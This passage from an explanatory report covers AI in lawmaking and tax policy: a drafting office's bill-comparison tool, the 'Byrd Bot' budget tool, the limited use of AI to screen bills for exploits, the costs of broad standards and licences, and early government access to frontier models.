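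The drafting office uses one AI tool of its own, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change the US Code and reports an error when it can't place a change with confidence. The tool helps people see what a bill says, but it doesn't search for ways to exploit the bill. Staff were also evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

Some lawmakers use AI to get around their own procedural obstacles. In January 2026, a group of conservative House Republicans used a tool called the "Byrd Bot" to help craft a $1.6 trillion plan of spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool writes text to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill can contain if it is to pass by a simple majority.

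No legislature or tax agency appears to routinely use AI to screen bills for exploits. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could test proposed laws with a system like SocioHack, if experts check the results. Tax agencies mostly apply AI to tax returns, as the IRS did when it sorted Employee Retention Credit claims by risk. This can reveal an exploit only after people have used it, sometimes years later.

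### What does a stronger defence cost?

Broad standards make it harder for honest people to comply. Suppose a clear rule lets 100,000 businesses work out their own tax, but an exploit costs the government $40 million a year. A vaguer rule stops the exploit, but each business now spends $500 on advice about what it owes, or $50 million in total. AI could make that advice cheaper by predicting how a court would apply the rule, but the same prediction would show avoiders how far they could safely go.

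Licences have a similar drawback, because everyone has to wait for permission, including people who would never have used an exploit. Faster repairs also leave less time for public comment, which is how an agency learns that its patch would hurt somebody it hadn't considered.

Some governments will be less able to defend themselves than others. Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters and notes that laws in the Caribbean aren't readily available online. An AI system can't check a bill against laws it can't read, but a multinational company could pay someone to collect them.

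A government could also try to stay ahead of avoiders by getting the best models first. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That might be enough time to find many of the loopholes in a tax code, but not enough for Congress to close them. A longer delay would give lawmakers more time, but honest taxpayers would also wait longer for better advice.
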